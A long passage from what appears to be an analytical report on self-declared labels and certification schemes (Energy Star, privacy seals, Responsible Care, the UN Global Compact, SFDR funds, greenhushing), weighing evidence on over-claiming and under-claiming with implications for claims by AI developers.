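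Enforcement was limited up to October 2013. In 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought six cases over false claims of membership. All six companies were small, and the FTC imposed no sanctions on them. It later briefly included Safe Harbor concerns in cases against Google, Facebook and MySpace. Galexia's lists of false claimants were sent to the authorities but appear to have had little effect.

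Only six of the 208 known false claims, about 3 percent, led to cases, and even those six companies escaped sanctions. In Hilton's terms, the expected penalty was little more than the risk of embarrassment. A company could gain from a false claim whenever appearing to be a member was worth more than the effort of adding a sentence to its privacy policy. Publishing the membership list made false claims easy to detect, but it couldn't deter anyone without a penalty.

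Even with so little enforcement, six claims in seven were true. But a true claim meant only that the company had joined the scheme, not that it protected anyone's data. More than 30 percent of organisations did not name the body that would handle privacy complaints, although the scheme required it, and some of the bodies that members chose charged consumers hundreds of dollars an hour.

### Twenty invented products

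Energy Star relied on self-declaration for most of its first two decades. By 2009, more than 2,400 manufacturers had the label on over 40,000 models. In most product categories, manufacturers reported their own figures, and the internal auditor of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the agency did not verify most of them (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2007). Manufacturers could also label and sell a product before submitting its test results.

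GAO investigated whether someone could get the Energy Star label by lying. Between June 2009 and March 2010, its investigators set up four fake manufacturers, with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks, and nobody from the programme called or visited. The investigators then applied for the label for 20 products that didn't exist, submitting figures that met the standard for each one.

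The programme approved 15 of the 20, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. One application claimed that a dehumidifier was 20 percent more efficient than any similar product on the list, and officials accepted an email confirming the figure. They also approved a room air cleaner whose photograph showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The best-known approval was for a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system checked its energy figures, which were plausible, and probably nobody read the description.

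Only four of the 20 products belonged to categories that required independent verification. Officials contacted the outside body about two of them, a ventilating fan and a light bulb, and rejected both. For the third, an air cleaner, they asked the company whether it met an outside safety standard and accepted its answer. The programme never responded about the fourth, a string of decorative lights. Of the 16 products that needed no verification, the programme approved 14 and rejected none. Outside checks therefore seem to have worked when officials contacted the outside body, though two rejections are a small sample.

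Officials told GAO that the threat of prosecution for false statements would deter manufacturers. But the warning on the application forms cited the wrong part of the US legal code, and some forms had no warning. The warning also covered only intentional falsehoods.

GAO's investigation shows that a company could easily get the label by lying, but it does not show how many real manufacturers lied. The fake companies had no brand to damage and no products that an inspector could buy and test. The investigators also did not examine whether later checks would have caught a real product that failed.

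EPA and DOE had already planned stricter screening, and they sped it up after the investigation. From April 2010, manufacturers had to submit a laboratory report before using the label, and EPA staff reviewed each application, according to EPA and DOE's *U.S. EPA, DOE Announce Changes to Bolster ENERGY STAR Program* (2010). At first the report could still come from the manufacturer's own laboratory, according to EPA's *Resuming Product Qualifications* (2010). That would not have stopped a determined liar, but it did require honest manufacturers to test before they claimed the label. Under later rules, independent certification bodies would review the test data before a product got the label, and further tests would follow once it was on sale, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*.

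### When self-declaration works

Real Energy Star products had done much better in a test shortly before GAO's fake companies applied. For the EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009), auditors bought two units each of 60 labelled models, which the manufacturers had certified themselves, and sent them to a government laboratory. Of the 120 units, 118 (98 percent) met the standard, and both failures were the same model of printer. The scheme therefore had very few false claims among products on sale, even though it went on to accept GAO's fake petrol-powered alarm clock.

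Labelled products were also more likely than unlabelled ones to meet the standard, so buyers who wanted an efficient product were right to prefer them. The auditors tested 30 unlabelled units from the same three categories (DVD and audio products, computer monitors and printers), and 18 (60 percent) met the standard.

Penalties alone don't explain this. EPA itself had tested only 160 models by the end of 2006. The standard was easy to meet, as the unlabelled products show, so most manufacturers had little to gain by lying. Power use is simple to measure, and some companies tested their rivals' products, which may have discouraged false claims. The sample didn't include freezers or refrigerators, the products in the Haier and LG cases.

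Compliance has been slightly lower under the verified scheme. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports a rate of 94 percent for 2023, when certification bodies tested 1,218 models and EPA disqualified 74. The lower rate may reflect which models were tested rather than any effect of verification on the reliability of claims. ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities* allows EPA to nominate up to half of the models for testing, and it presumably nominates those it suspects. The 2023 tests also covered many more kinds of product. Lighting accounted for 45 of the 74 disqualifications but only 132 of the models tested, although some disqualified models may have failed tests in earlier years. Still, the disqualifications show that an outside check before labelling can't replace checks on products already in the shops.

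The main argument for self-declaration is that it saves the cost of checking products that are nearly all fine. The 2009 audit cost $489,338, including staff time, or about $6,500 for each of the 75 models tested. At that rate, checking all 40,000 labelled models would have cost around $260 million. Routine tests are surely cheaper than an audit, but self-declaration would still save money. If an authority can test a small sample and penalize false claims heavily, every producer has a reason to be honest, and only a few products need a test. CE marking relies on this arrangement for many goods.

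The penalty can be a recall or repair order instead of a fine. Haier agreed to repair its freezers in customers' homes for free, and such repairs can cost a manufacturer far more than a modest fine. These orders also suit careless claims, because the company has to pay whether or not it knew about the fault.

Self-declaration backed by penalties is less suitable when a spot check can't reveal the fault. An inspector can measure a printer's power use in a laboratory, but can't rule out rare failures of an AI system as easily. This makes penalties for false statements by AI developers harder to enforce, since somebody has to show that the statement was false. The harm done before anyone detects the fault must also be tolerable. A freezer that wastes electricity for a year does limited damage, and its maker can repair it. Withdrawing an AI system wouldn't undo the help it had already given someone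 to build a biological weapon.

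## Whether labelled producers are worse than unlabelled ones

Researchers have to compare labelled and unlabelled producers on an outside measure of quality to tell which are worse. Counting false claims isn't enough, because products without the label may be worse still. The Energy Star audit made this comparison on a small scale, and the results favoured the labelled products. Studies of privacy seals and industry pledges cover far more producers, and several found that worse producers were more likely to have the label.

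### Privacy seals on half a million websites

Edelman compared websites that held a privacy seal with websites that did not. The sample was about half a million of the most visited sites, as listed by a large American internet provider. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites with software. The software entered a different email address in each form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered, each on its own virtual computer, and scanned for spyware.

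| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were less likely to be trustworthy than sites without it. The seal appeared on 0.38 percent of untrustworthy sites, compared with 0.17 percent of trustworthy ones. Still, about 95 percent of the sites with the seal were trustworthy, so it was a reason to be only slightly more cautious.

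Of the 287 sites with the rival seal, BBBOnLine, three failed. At the average rate, about seven would have failed, but chance alone would produce three or fewer failures about 7 percent of the time, so we can't be sure that these sites were better than the rest.

About 99.8 percent of trustworthy sites had no TRUSTe seal, and few of them can have declined it out of scruple. Most presumably never applied, since the seal could cost thousands of dollars a year and many sites had little use for it. Labelled producers can therefore be worse than unlabelled ones even if no producer holds back out of scruple, as long as bad producers want the label more than good ones do.

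Edelman checked other explanations for the gap. Popular sites might be both safer and more likely to have a seal, and commercial sites might differ from non-profit ones. Allowing for traffic and type of address (.com, .org or other) reduced the estimated effect by only about a fifth.

Site complexity matters more, because a site with sign-up forms and downloads has more reason to want a seal than a few pages of plain text, and more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. When Edelman looked only at sites with forms or downloads, the estimated effect of the TRUSTe seal was about half as large, though still statistically significant. If 5 percent of such sites without the seal were untrustworthy, an effect of that size would mean about 7 percent of those with it were. The headline finding that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy therefore probably overstates how bad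 a sign the seal was. For BBBOnLine, Edelman's table and text are inconsistent about whether the seal was a good or bad sign among complex sites, and the estimate isn't statistically significant either way.

Edelman also recovered TRUSTe's membership lists from the Internet Archive. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.7 percent of 1,527 members in August 2000 and 3.4 percent of 1,554 in January 2006. The 1998 figure is weak evidence, because a group of 28 ordinary sites would include no untrustworthy ones about half the time. But the share doubled between 2000 and 2006, as one would expect if users learned slowly and kept trusting the seal because of its early members.

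These figures cover all of TRUSTe's members, whereas the 5.4 percent covers only those on the list of popular sites. Edelman also had to judge every year's members by the ratings they had when he did the study, so the series shows that the membership changed but not how any site behaved in a given year.

### TRUSTe's objections

When Edelman posted an early version of the study in 2006, TRUSTe (2006) disputed it in a blog post and called its own process rigorous. It said that 12 percent of applicants did not earn the seal, and that every site that did had to change its policies, practices or website first. It also responded to Edelman's criticism of four sites he had named as bad examples. It said that two had left the programme, a third had never been a member and was on the public list because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification programme.

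Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the two departed sites, Maxmoolah, had held the seal for more than 13 months. The database error also appeared to cover at least six near-identical sites. Even if all seven were among the 50 untrustworthy sites, removing them would leave 43 of 917, or 4.7 percent, still nearly twice the rate for other sites.

TRUSTe had a stronger argument when it objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The seal meant that a site disclosed how it used personal data and gave visitors a choice. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. Maxmoolah offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of partners' offers, and a test address given to it received 485 emails a week from many senders. But its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses with other companies,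 so it may well have met TRUSTe's standard.

Edelman's 50 sites therefore can't be counted as 50 over-claims, but they do show that the seal was a poor guide to whether a site was safe to deal with, which is probably what visitors took it to mean. There is less evidence on privacy itself, but it points the same way. An earlier study by LaRose and Rifon, which Edelman cites, scored 200 sites by hand and found that the privacy policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites.

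Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. This is a reason to look closely at the choice of measure, but less of a reason to doubt the counts, which came largely from automated tests.

Since TRUSTe relied mainly on self-assessments, its seal worked much like a self-declared label with a fee attached.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

American factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals must report their emissions to the EPA, whether or not they belong to an industry's voluntary programme. Researchers can therefore compare the emissions of members and non-members.

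The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body for the chemical industry, created the Responsible Care scheme in 1989. The industry's reputation was poor at the time, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members agreed to ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no emissions targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association required no outside check, and in the first decade it expelled nobody for falling short.

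King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit. They scored each firm by how far its facilities' emissions were above or below that estimate.

Dirtier firms were more likely to be members in 1990. The estimates imply that emissions one standard deviation above the norm would raise a firm's chance of membership from 9 percent, about the average, to about 12 percent. Being in a branch of the industry one standard deviation dirtier than average would raise the same firm's chance to about 20 percent. Large companies and well-known ones were also more likely to belong, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name.

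These figures are weaker evidence of adverse selection than they seem. Responsible Care came with membership of a trade association dating from 1872, so most of the 130 participants in 1990 had presumably joined for other reasons. Firms that entered between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, since they knew what they were joining. They were also dirtier than firms that stayed out, but the estimated effect was about half as large and only borderline significant. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving.

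They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were, like the hospitals that scanned more patients.

It is less clear whether members slackened after joining. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. According to one set of estimates, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, and members only about 2 points faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it.

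King and Lenox also measured improvement relative to the norm for each branch. Members again improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant after allowing for fixed differences between firms. There is no sign in the data that membership made companies cleaner, but the evidence that it made them slacken is not firm. If members' early emissions looked high only because they reported more, they may have improved more slowly just because they had fewer easy improvements left.

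### Four trade associations

Responsible Care covers only one industry, and other programmes have attracted different kinds of firms. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises a comparison of four trade-association programmes by Lenox and Jennifer Nash. It covered more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Firms that polluted more tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The summary doesn't give the size of either effect.

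Lenox and Nash suspect that expulsion explains the difference. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. A polluter has less reason to join if it expects the association to throw it out. This is a reasonable guess, but with only four programmes, some other difference between them could be the cause.

Lenox also describes firms that do the environmental work but don't join. A small, clean company may already have its own environmental programme that membership would disrupt, or may not want to be associated with dirtier members. If many companies reason this way, bad members drive away good ones, as in Akerlof's used-car market. Lenox offers this as a possibility and does not count such firms.

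### The UN Global Compact

The United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to support principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. A company joins by sending a letter of commitment from its chief executive. It must then report its progress every year, but nobody verifies the reports. Until 2009, the Compact removed a company only after four years without a report.

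*“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) compares the 42 members among 2,950 large American companies with the non-members between 2000 and 2010. It uses ratings from KLD, which scores companies on their social and environmental record. KLD lists "concerns", such as hazardous waste or labour controversies, separately from "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy. Most companies had neither, and 83 percent had no concerns.

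Companies that later joined already had more concerns and more strengths than others. Both numbers rose further after they joined. Relative to the change at non-members over the same years, members gained about 0.5 concerns and 1.1 strengths per company.

Roughly half of the gap seems to have come from selection, meaning that it existed before the companies joined. Members' concerns were about 1.5 standard deviations higher than those of other companies. The gap fell to about 0.7 when Berliner and Prakash allowed for fixed differences between companies, which takes account of each one's earlier record. When they compared members only with companies of similar size and profit in the same sector, the rise in concerns after joining was about half as large, at 0.36 standard deviations, but still significant.

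Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took cheap steps and avoided expensive ones. A company can write a human rights policy in a few weeks, but it may have to rebuild a factory to reduce its hazardous waste. They cite a study by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel that found KLD's ratings of environmental concerns were correlated with actual pollution and violations, but its ratings of environmental strengths were not.

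Raters may also look harder at companies that have made a public pledge. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found signs of extra scrutiny of members' strengths but not of their concerns. Companies may also join when they expect trouble, for instance because they are expanding into countries with poor labour standards, in which case their concerns would have risen anyway. Berliner and Prakash tried to rule this out by using only the part of membership that other companies' decisions to join can predict. This gave an effect of 3.5 standard deviations, large enough to cast some doubt on the method. With 42 members, the evidence about which companies choose to join is stronger than the evidence that they slacken after joining.

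The Compact never claimed to select good companies. Georg Kell, its executive director, said in 2010 that it had deliberately made joining easy so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others. A poor record at entry isn't a failure by that standard, but membership still misleads customers who take it as a sign of good conduct.

Members may be better in other ways. Thrall (2021) found that membership makes companies more likely to respond openly when campaigners accuse them of human rights abuses. A customer might reasonably expect a member to answer such accusations, but not to have a better human rights record.

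### Schemes with better results

ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems, requires an audit by an outside body and has a better record. Michael Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a study of thousands of American manufacturing facilities, found that cleaner facilities were more likely to adopt the standard, and that adopters then improved more than similar facilities that had not adopted it. King and Lenox found the opposite on both points in the chemical industry.

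The evidence on ISO 14001 is mixed, according to Berliner and Prakash's review. Potoski and Prakash found that American facilities complied better with the Clean Air Act after adopting the standard, and Russo found that adopters reduced their emissions. But Andrews and colleagues found some evidence that adoption made no difference to environmental performance, and Dahlström and colleagues found that certification didn't improve British facilities' compliance with regulations.

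Members also did better in 33/50, an EPA programme that asked companies to cut releases of certain toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Khanna and Damon found that participants reduced their emissions more than non-participants did.

These successes may be exceptions. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports that Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary environmental programmes, including ISO 14001 and Responsible Care, and concluded that such programmes fall short of expectations.

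### Why some labels attract better producers

The table sets out the main comparisons, including the Energy Star audit.

| Scheme | Outside check before joining | Members compared with non-members | Change after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | Light | Worse | Not measured |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | Detailed | Possibly better | Not measured |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None | Worse | No faster than non-members |
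| UN Global Compact | None | More concerns, more strengths | Both rose |
| ISO 14001 | Independent audit | Better in Toffel's study | Mixed findings |
| Energy Star in 2009 | None for most products | Better | Not measured |

Outside checks are the obvious explanation, and the two privacy seals provide the closest comparison. Both certifiers depended on fees from the sites they certified and charged similar amounts. But BBBOnLine also required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. Local staff who knew the area could assess applicants, and Edelman reports that industry sources credited this evaluation for the seal's better results.

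The checks also kept the scheme small. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. It checked the roughly fifty thousand members of its separate Reliability seal less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than holders of the privacy seal.

Responsible Care is evidence against relying on checks alone. The programme made outside certification compulsory from 2005, so researchers could compare the scheme with and without it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Berliner and Prakash cite a 2013 draft of this paper that had found a marked improvement, with members starting to pollute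 less than non-members. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

One possible reason is that an auditor can only check what the standard requires. The original codes called for management practices and left each company to set its own targets, so a plant could pass an honest audit without reducing its emissions. Certification might still have discouraged some bad companies from joining, but both studies tested only its effect on performance. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017, but its figures cover members only, so they can't show whether members perform better or worse than non-members.

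Expulsion may also matter, as Lenox and Nash suspect, but trade associations would find it hard to use. They depend on their members for support, and Lenox points out that fining members could raise antitrust concerns. TRUSTe had a similar problem, since it earned fees only from the sites it certified.

The American nuclear industry got round this with government help. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that judged the scheme highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. They suggest that effective self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders.

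Energy Star did well in 2009 with few checks, so a check before labelling isn't always necessary. Its standard was a number that anyone with the right equipment could measure. The 33/50 programme also had numerical targets, and EPA already collected emissions data from the companies. Companies find it harder to benefit from an empty promise when outsiders can measure the result. Responsible Care's codes and the Global Compact's principles had no comparable test.

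A requirement for joining can also screen out worse producers, but only if it is harder for them to meet. TRUSTe's fee didn't keep out untrustworthy sites, and it may have put off good ones with less to gain from looking safe. An audit can screen producers because a well-run factory can pass it with less effort than a badly run one.

Admitting a fault can also distinguish careful companies from careless ones, even without an outside check first. Unlike ticking a box that says it complies, reporting a violation requires a company to have looked for one. EPA reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Jodi Short, 2011) found that companies that made these reports later improved their compliance and environmental performance. This suggests that EPA was right to have shifted enforcement away from them.

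## Under-claiming: why producers that qualify stay silent

Many producers that qualify for a label don't use it. IKEA has bought certified timber for years but doesn't mention it on the box, according to *Strategic silence*, a 2018 LSE Business Review article by Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis. The usual name for this is "greenhushing", though Falchi, Grolleau and Mzoughi call it "green blushing".

Silence supports the story of the scrupulous developer only if scruple is the reason for it. There are at least five possible reasons:

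| Why a qualifying producer stays silent | Does it doubt the claim? | What might persuade it to speak |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't sure that it meets the standard | Yes | More testing, or a clearer standard |
| It fears legal liability | Sometimes | Legal protection for claims made in good faith |
| It fears being called a hypocrite | No, but it has other faults | A better record elsewhere |
| Buyers dislike the label | No | Buyers who understand the label |
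| Its reputation is so good that claiming would look weak | No | A tougher standard, or compulsory disclosure |

Only the first reason is plainly scruple. The second can be, if the company fears a lawsuit because its claim might be wrong.

### Doubt about the claim

Khan, Acuti and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation of how and why organizations enact greenhushing*, studied the online content and sustainability ratings of 300 hotels and interviewed 16 marketers in service industries. Nieto-Garcia, Acuti and Khan (2025), in *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses downplaying their environmental wins*, report that 62 percent of the hotels' websites had no information about sustainability. Some of the marketers feared accusations of greenwashing, and some weren't confident that their practices did any good. Many relied on outside certificates instead of making the claim themselves.

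But Khan and colleagues found that silence was especially common among the less sustainable hotels. A hotel that does little has little to report, so many of the silent hotels weren't under-claiming. Managers who doubted their own practices may also have been right. Guests choosing between hotels should not have taken silence as a sign of scruples and good practice.

### The funds that gave up their label

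European fund managers faced a similar doubt in 2022, with far more money involved. Since March 2021, the EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation has required them to explain how their funds deal with environmental and social matters. Funds with a sustainable-investment objective report under Article 9, those that promote environmental or social characteristics report under Article 8, and the rest fall under Article 6. Managers choose the article themselves. The articles set disclosure rules, but the industry soon treated them as labels, calling Article 9 funds "dark green" and Article 8 funds "light green".

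Managers moved 307 funds down from Article 9, the top category, to Article 8 between the end of September 2022 and early January 2023, according to *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (Bioy, Wang and Carabia, 2023), a report for the research firm Morningstar. The funds held €175 billion, 40 percent of the assets in Article 9. Only 23 funds moved up to Article 9.

Two changes had made the label riskier to hold. In the summer of 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, clarified that Article 9 funds could hold only sustainable investments, apart from cash and hedges. From January 2023, managers also had to publish much more detail about each fund.

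Many of the managers were probably correcting over-claims. To count as sustainable, an investment must contribute to an environmental or social objective without significantly harming any other, and the company must be well governed. A fund that invests across the whole stock market will struggle to meet that test for every holding, and most of the actively managed funds that moved were broad funds. The largest, Pictet's €10.4 billion Global Megatrend Selection, covers 12 themes, most but not all of which have a distinct environmental or social aim.

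Other managers may have been under-claiming. About 126 of the downgraded funds, or 41 percent, were index funds, and nearly all of these tracked climate benchmarks that EU law defines. A "Paris-aligned" benchmark must have a carbon footprint at least 50 percent below that of the market it draws on, and a "climate-transition" benchmark at least 30 percent below. Both must then cut emissions by at least 7 percent a year.

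Managers of these funds explained that the indexes weren't designed to hold only sustainable investments as the regulation defines them. Some said they would return to Article 9 if regulators confirmed that the benchmarks qualified automatically. The EU's financial supervisors had asked the European Commission about this in November 2022. The Norwegian manager DNB kept its funds in Article 9 while waiting for the answer, and Danske Invest seems to have done the same.

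In April 2023 the Commission answered that funds tracking these benchmarks did qualify, so the managers who had moved them had given up a label the funds were entitled to. Bioy and colleagues report that such funds held almost half of the downgraded equity assets, which comes to roughly €75 billion. On the Commission's reading, a little over 40 percent of the money that left the top category was in funds that under-claimed, and much of the rest was probably in funds whose managers were correcting over-claims.

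The ruling settled a legal question, though, and an index fund can satisfy it while holding companies that many savers wouldn't call sustainable. The Commission also let managers decide how to measure an investment's contribution to an objective. Because the standard is so loose, nobody can count over-claims or under-claims with much confidence.

Some funds that stayed in Article 9 were not much stricter than those that left. More than a third planned a minimum of 70 percent sustainable investments or less, and only 6.3 percent planned between 90 and 100 percent, although ESMA had said that practically all of a fund's investments had to qualify as sustainable. Actual holdings may have been greener, because a planned minimum is a cautious figure. Still, some managers who left may have taken the rule more seriously than some who stayed, which is how the scrupulous and careless developers would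 behave. To test this, researchers would need to compare the two groups' holdings fund by fund.

The rules are still changing. ESMA's guidelines on fund names, which have applied to existing funds since May 2025, require a fund with a word such as "sustainable" in its name to invest at least 80 percent of its money in line with its stated aims. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing Articles 8 and 9 with three categories: sustainable funds, transition funds and a broader group with some environmental or social approach. Each would have a 70 percent minimum and a list of banned investments. Managers will keep using the old articles until a new law applies.

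### Claims that invite an attack

A company can be certain a claim is true and still fear the consequences of making it. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the year of greenhushing* (2025) reports that American companies have become quieter about sustainability because of the Trump administration, defeats in court and new legal attacks. It cites a survey of 75 firms in which 85 percent had kept or expanded their sustainability programmes, but only 16 percent had publicly reaffirmed them. One employee said their company didn't want "a target on our backs".

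The gap between 85 and 16 percent overstates deliberate silence, because a firm that doesn't publicly reaffirm a programme isn't necessarily hiding it. But where companies do keep quiet for this reason, their silence reflects how exposed they are to attack and is a poor guide to how carefully they check their claims.

Carlos and Lewis studied another fear, looking hypocritical. They searched company reports and press releases from 1999 to 2014 to see which members of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies judged to be leaders in sustainability, publicized their membership. The share rose from 15 percent in 1999, the index's first year, to 78 percent in 2014. Carlos and Lewis attribute the rise to growing recognition of the index. Much of the early silence was therefore probably indifference to a label that few people knew.

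Companies with a recent oil spill, environmental lawsuit or similar trouble were less likely to publish their membership in the index. The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices belonged to the index for 14 years in a row and reported it every year except during a two-year period when it faced a lawsuit over its plan to build a campus in an environmentally sensitive area.

These companies had all qualified for the index, so those that stayed silent about it were under-claiming. But the silent companies tended to have worse recent records, including oil spills, so an investor who favoured them for their apparent modesty would have been misled.

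### Labels that buyers dislike

Some California wineries stay silent because they think the label would put buyers off. Delmas and Grant (2008), in *Eco-Labeling Strategies*, examined 13,426 California wines of the 1998 to 2005 vintages. Only 314 came from grapes that an outside body had certified as organic or biodynamic (a related method that manages the farm as a self-sustaining ecosystem). About 108 of these, roughly a third, had a label saying so.

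Most certified wineries used the label (16 of the 28 that held a certificate). Sullivan, in *For California vintners, it's not easy being green*, reports that only a third of vintners with certified grapes used it, but that figure is actually the share of wines.

Delmas and Grant estimated how certification and the label each affected price, controlling for the wine's tasting score, grape, region and vintage, and for fixed differences between wineries. Certification was associated with a 13 percent higher price, and the label with a 20 percent lower one. Together, these estimates imply that a labelled bottle sold for about 7 percent less than a conventional one, but that difference isn't statistically significant, so the label may only have cancelled the certification premium.

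The 20 percent figure is only weak evidence that the label lowered prices. The estimate adjusts for fixed differences between wineries, so it depends on changes within each winery, and only 15 became certified during the period. Without that adjustment, the label's estimated effect shrinks to about 2 percent and is no longer significant.

Wineries had reason to fear that the word "organic" would put buyers off. In the United States, "organic wine" has no added sulphites, the preservatives that help wine keep. It got a bad name in the 1970s and 1980s because it often turned to vinegar. Wine made from organic grapes can contain sulphites and doesn't have this problem, but in a survey of 400 Californians, only 19 percent knew the difference. Tony Coturri, a winemaker with certified vineyards, kept "organic" off his bottles because he thought the word carried "a stigma".

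Winemakers like Coturri didn't doubt that their grapes were organic. In blind tastings, the labelled wines didn't score clearly better or worse than the certified wines without a label. Some other growers farm organically but never apply for a certificate, because they want to be free to save a crop with chemicals in a bad year. They are closer to scrupulous producers, since they avoid a promise they might break.

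Small tourism businesses in England's Peak District also kept quiet about their sustainability work, partly to please customers. *Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2016) compared sustainability audits of 31 businesses with their websites. The websites mentioned only 30 percent of the businesses' sustainability actions, and just one mentioned climate change. They focused on what guests would enjoy and played down anything that might make guests feel guilty.

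The audits recorded what each business did, so they are better evidence of under-claiming than a count of hotel websites that make no claims. But the 30 percent figure doesn't show why businesses left practices out. A guesthouse that leaves its low-energy light bulbs off its website may only be keeping the page short. The figure also doesn't show whether the businesses that claimed less were greener than the others.

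### When claiming looks weak

A producer with an excellent reputation may stay silent because a claim would make it look insecure. In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2018) show how this can happen even when claims are free and always true.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and any producer with a quality of at least 0.4 can prove that it meets the standard. Buyers also have their own information, such as a friend's opinion, which is favourable with a probability equal to the producer's quality. A producer of quality 0.9 therefore gets a favourable opinion 90 percent of the time.

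If nobody claims the label, a buyer who hears a good word will expect a quality of 2/3, and one who hears a bad word will expect 1/3. A silent producer of quality *q* can then expect an average rating of

*q* × 2/3 + (1 − *q*) × 1/3 = 1/3 + *q*/3

Suppose one producer does claim the label, and buyers suspect that only a producer that barely passed would do so. They rate it at 0.4. If it did barely pass, silence would have earned it 0.47 on average. If its quality was 0.9, silence would have earned it 0.63. Claiming hurts every producer that qualifies, but it hurts the weakest of them least, so the buyers' suspicion is reasonable.

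Universal silence is only one possible outcome. If buyers instead take silence as a bad sign, as they do in Kartik's model, every qualifying producer will claim the label. The outcome depends on what people have come to expect.

There can also be a mixed outcome if buyers' own information is better at picking out the very best producers. In Harbaugh and To's example, the chance of a good word is *q*³ instead of *q*. Producers between 0.4 and 0.87 claim the label, while those above 0.87 stay silent, along with those that fail the standard. The equations imply these ratings:

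| What the buyer has heard | Rating with the label | Rating without it |
|---|---|---|
| A good word | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| A bad word | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Among producers they have heard good things about, buyers should prefer those without the label. But labelled producers are still better on average (0.64 compared with 0.38), even when the best producers all stay silent, because the silent group also includes every producer that failed.

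A tougher standard prevents this kind of silence. In the original example, once the standard is above 0.5, even a bare pass is good enough news to announce. Adding a higher grade can have the same effect.

Harbaugh and To tested the idea on economics professors, all with doctorates, at 26 public universities in California. At universities with doctoral programmes, 6 of 128 professors (5 percent) used a title such as "Dr" or "Professor" in their voicemail greeting, compared with 33 of 121 (27 percent) at universities without them. On course outlines, 1 of 124 used a title at universities with doctoral programmes, compared with 29 of 70 (41 percent) at the others.

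The pattern fits the model, but it has a simpler explanation. About 98 percent of the staff at the doctoral universities had the highest degree in their field, so students learned almost nothing new from a title there. At the other universities, only about 80 percent of full-time staff and a quarter of part-time staff had that degree, so a title was worth mentioning. The comparison is also between institutions, so it doesn't show that the better professors at any one university used their titles less.

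Harbaugh and To cite research by Bederson and colleagues, who found that among restaurants with an A for hygiene, the cleanest were less likely than the others to display the grade.

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) looks for a similar pattern among 1,512 large listed companies from 2003 to 2022. It gives each company two scores between 0 and 1. The internal score counts actions such as setting up a committee on social responsibility or committing to reduce pollution. The external score counts public steps, such as reporting on efforts to cut greenhouse gases or endorsing the UN Global Compact.

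In the study's model, a company that publicises more is more likely to be investigated. Suppose a well-run company passes 80 percent of investigations and a badly run one passes 40 percent. The formula implies that a company publicises most when outsiders think there is about a 35 percent chance that it is well run. If they already put the chance at 90 percent, it publicises less than a tenth as much, because another good verdict would barely improve its reputation.

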